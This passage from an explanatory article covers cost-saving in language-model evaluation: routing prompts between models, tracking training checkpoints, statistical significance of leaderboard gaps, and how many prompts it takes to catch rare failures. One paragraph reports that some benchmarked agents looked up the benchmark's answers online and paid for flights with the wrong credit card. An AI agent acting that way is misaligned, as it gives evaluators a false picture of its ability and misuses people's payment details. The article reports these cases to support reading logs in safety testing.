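This was also a fairly easy test, partly because the test prompts came from the same tasks as the training prompts. The prompts contained between zero and ten worked examples, and GPT-3 probably failed most often when it had no example of the required output format, which is an easy pattern for an assessor to learn. Current models have fewer such obvious failures.

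### Sending each prompt to the cheapest adequate model

With several models available, one can choose a model for each prompt instead of only deciding whether to run one. This is called routing. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the best rule for a fixed average budget is to choose the model $m$ with the lowest value of

$$P(m \text{ fails on the prompt}) + \lambda \, c_m$$

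where $c_m$ is the model's cost and $\lambda$ sets how much a dollar counts against a failure. At $\lambda = 0.05$, one extra correct answer is worth $20. Here is an invented example with a cheap model that costs $0.10 per prompt and an expensive one that costs $3:

| Prompt | Cheap model fails | Expensive model fails | Cheap total | Expensive total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 3% | 0.055 | 0.18 | Cheap |
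| Hard | 60% | 20% | 0.605 | 0.35 | Expensive |
| Nearly hopeless | 99.8% | 90% | 1.003 | 1.05 | Neither |

Leaving a prompt unanswered counts as a certain failure at no cost, for a total of 1, so skipping is the best choice for the last prompt. The skipping rule above is therefore a special case of routing.

The proof assumes that the failure probabilities are known, but a router has to estimate them. For a new model, it relies on reference results, as a generic assessor does. One of the paper's two methods groups similar prompts into clusters and estimates how often the new model fails in each. A new model can then be added without retraining the router. In experiments on public benchmarks, Jitkrittum and colleagues routed prompts among more than 30 models that the router had not seen in training.

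A router should be compared with one that ignores the prompt. In the example, sending a random 31% of prompts to the expensive model and the rest to the cheap one would cost an average of $1 per prompt. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that such random routing is often hard to beat.

Routing is less sensitive than score estimation to errors that affect both models equally. If an assessor overrates both models by 5 points on a prompt, the choice between them doesn't change, but the overestimate can still change the decision about whether to skip the prompt.

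### Tracking training checkpoints

Developers test a model's checkpoints to see whether training is going well. Bowyer and colleagues point out that testing every checkpoint on dozens of benchmarks takes compute away from training and delays any correction. The Pythia project released 2,464 checkpoints of 16 models. Testing them all on 1,285 prompts would mean generating about 3.2 million answers, compared with about 246,000 for 100 reference prompts.

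Predictions for separate prompts can reveal a decline that the total score hides, such as worse results in law offset by better ones in arithmetic. A developer can also run every tenth checkpoint in full and use the results to train the predictor.

One hundred answers are too few to detect small changes. If two checkpoints get different results on ten of the 100 reference prompts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so a change of 2 points could easily be chance. If a skill is unrelated to all the reference prompts, the assessor won't detect its loss.

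### When to run everything

A model stronger than all past ones needs at least a random sample of its answers graded, because predictors trained on weaker models tend to underestimate its scores. Ndzomga recommends full runs after major jumps in capability, when starting a new benchmark, and when checking whether old results still apply.

A published ranking with small gaps needs a full run too, and even that may not be enough. Srinivasan and Menzies compared agents on 48 tasks from SWE-bench. The best run cost $170.78. A run that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

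This is because the comparison depends only on the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. If the agents are equally good, each such task is like a coin toss. The probability that all tosses favour the same agent is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, for five tosses and 3.1% for six. For a difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, one agent therefore has to win at least six tasks and lose none, which is a gap of 12.5 points on 48 tasks or 2 points on 307. The required gap grows if the weaker agent wins some tasks, or after a correction for comparing many pairs.

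Across seven benchmarks, Srinivasan and Menzies listed the agents that no cheaper agent matched in accuracy. In 27 of 35 cases, moving to the next more expensive agent on the list brought no statistically significant gain. Predictions add their own error, so they can't determine a ranking that complete results leave uncertain.

Someone who only wants to choose a good agent can skip most of the runs, even without an assessor. Successive halving spends the same amount on each candidate, drops the weaker half and repeats with the rest. On SWE-bench, it reached an 80% success rate at 6.6% of the cost of running everything. A choice counted as a success if the agent was affordable and not significantly worse than the best affordable one. This result assumes that the cost of each task is known beforehand, and the advantage shrinks when it isn't.

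Rare failures are a harder problem for a reference set. If a model fails badly on one prompt in 1,000, the chance that 100 random prompts contain no such failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%:

| Prompts run | Chance of seeing no failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | Above 3% |
| 1,285 | 28% | Above 0.23% |
| 3,000 | 5% | Above 0.1% |

Even a full run of the HELM-Lite test prompts would miss the problem more than a quarter of the time. As a rule of thumb, the number of prompts needed to rule out a failure rate is about three divided by that rate, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts.

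The past models' records don't solve this. If those models failed at the same rate, their 43,200 training answers would contain only about 43 failures to learn from. A new model may also fail in a way that no past model did.

A grade of 0 also does not distinguish a harmless mistake from a harmful one. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search agents' logs and found that some agents had paid for flights with the wrong credit card and others had looked up the benchmark's answers online. Predicting a result produces no logs in which to find such behavior.

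For these reasons, decisions about whether a model is safe to release should rest on actual runs. Safety testers are also under strong pressure to save time and money. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they describe getting days instead of weeks with some models before release, and say tests of hacking skills are becoming too expensive to build. When time is short, an assessor can help decide which prompts to run first, as long as nobody counts its predictions for the remaining prompts as test results.

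### A checklist

1. If running and grading all the target prompts is affordable, do that.
2. If only the benchmark score matters, grade a random sample and correct it with past models' results where they exist.
3. If the decision concerns safety or rare severe failures, run the model on about three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate, and read the logs.
4. If the result is a public ranking, run everything and check whether the gaps are larger than chance would explain.
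5. If a decision depends on each prompt, look for past records with the same prompts, settings and grading. Without them, build an assessor only if the number of new models will roughly match the number of past models to be bought.
6. Before relying on the assessor, grade a random sample of the new model's answers outside the reference set. If the predictions are clearly off, recalibrate them or go back to running the model.
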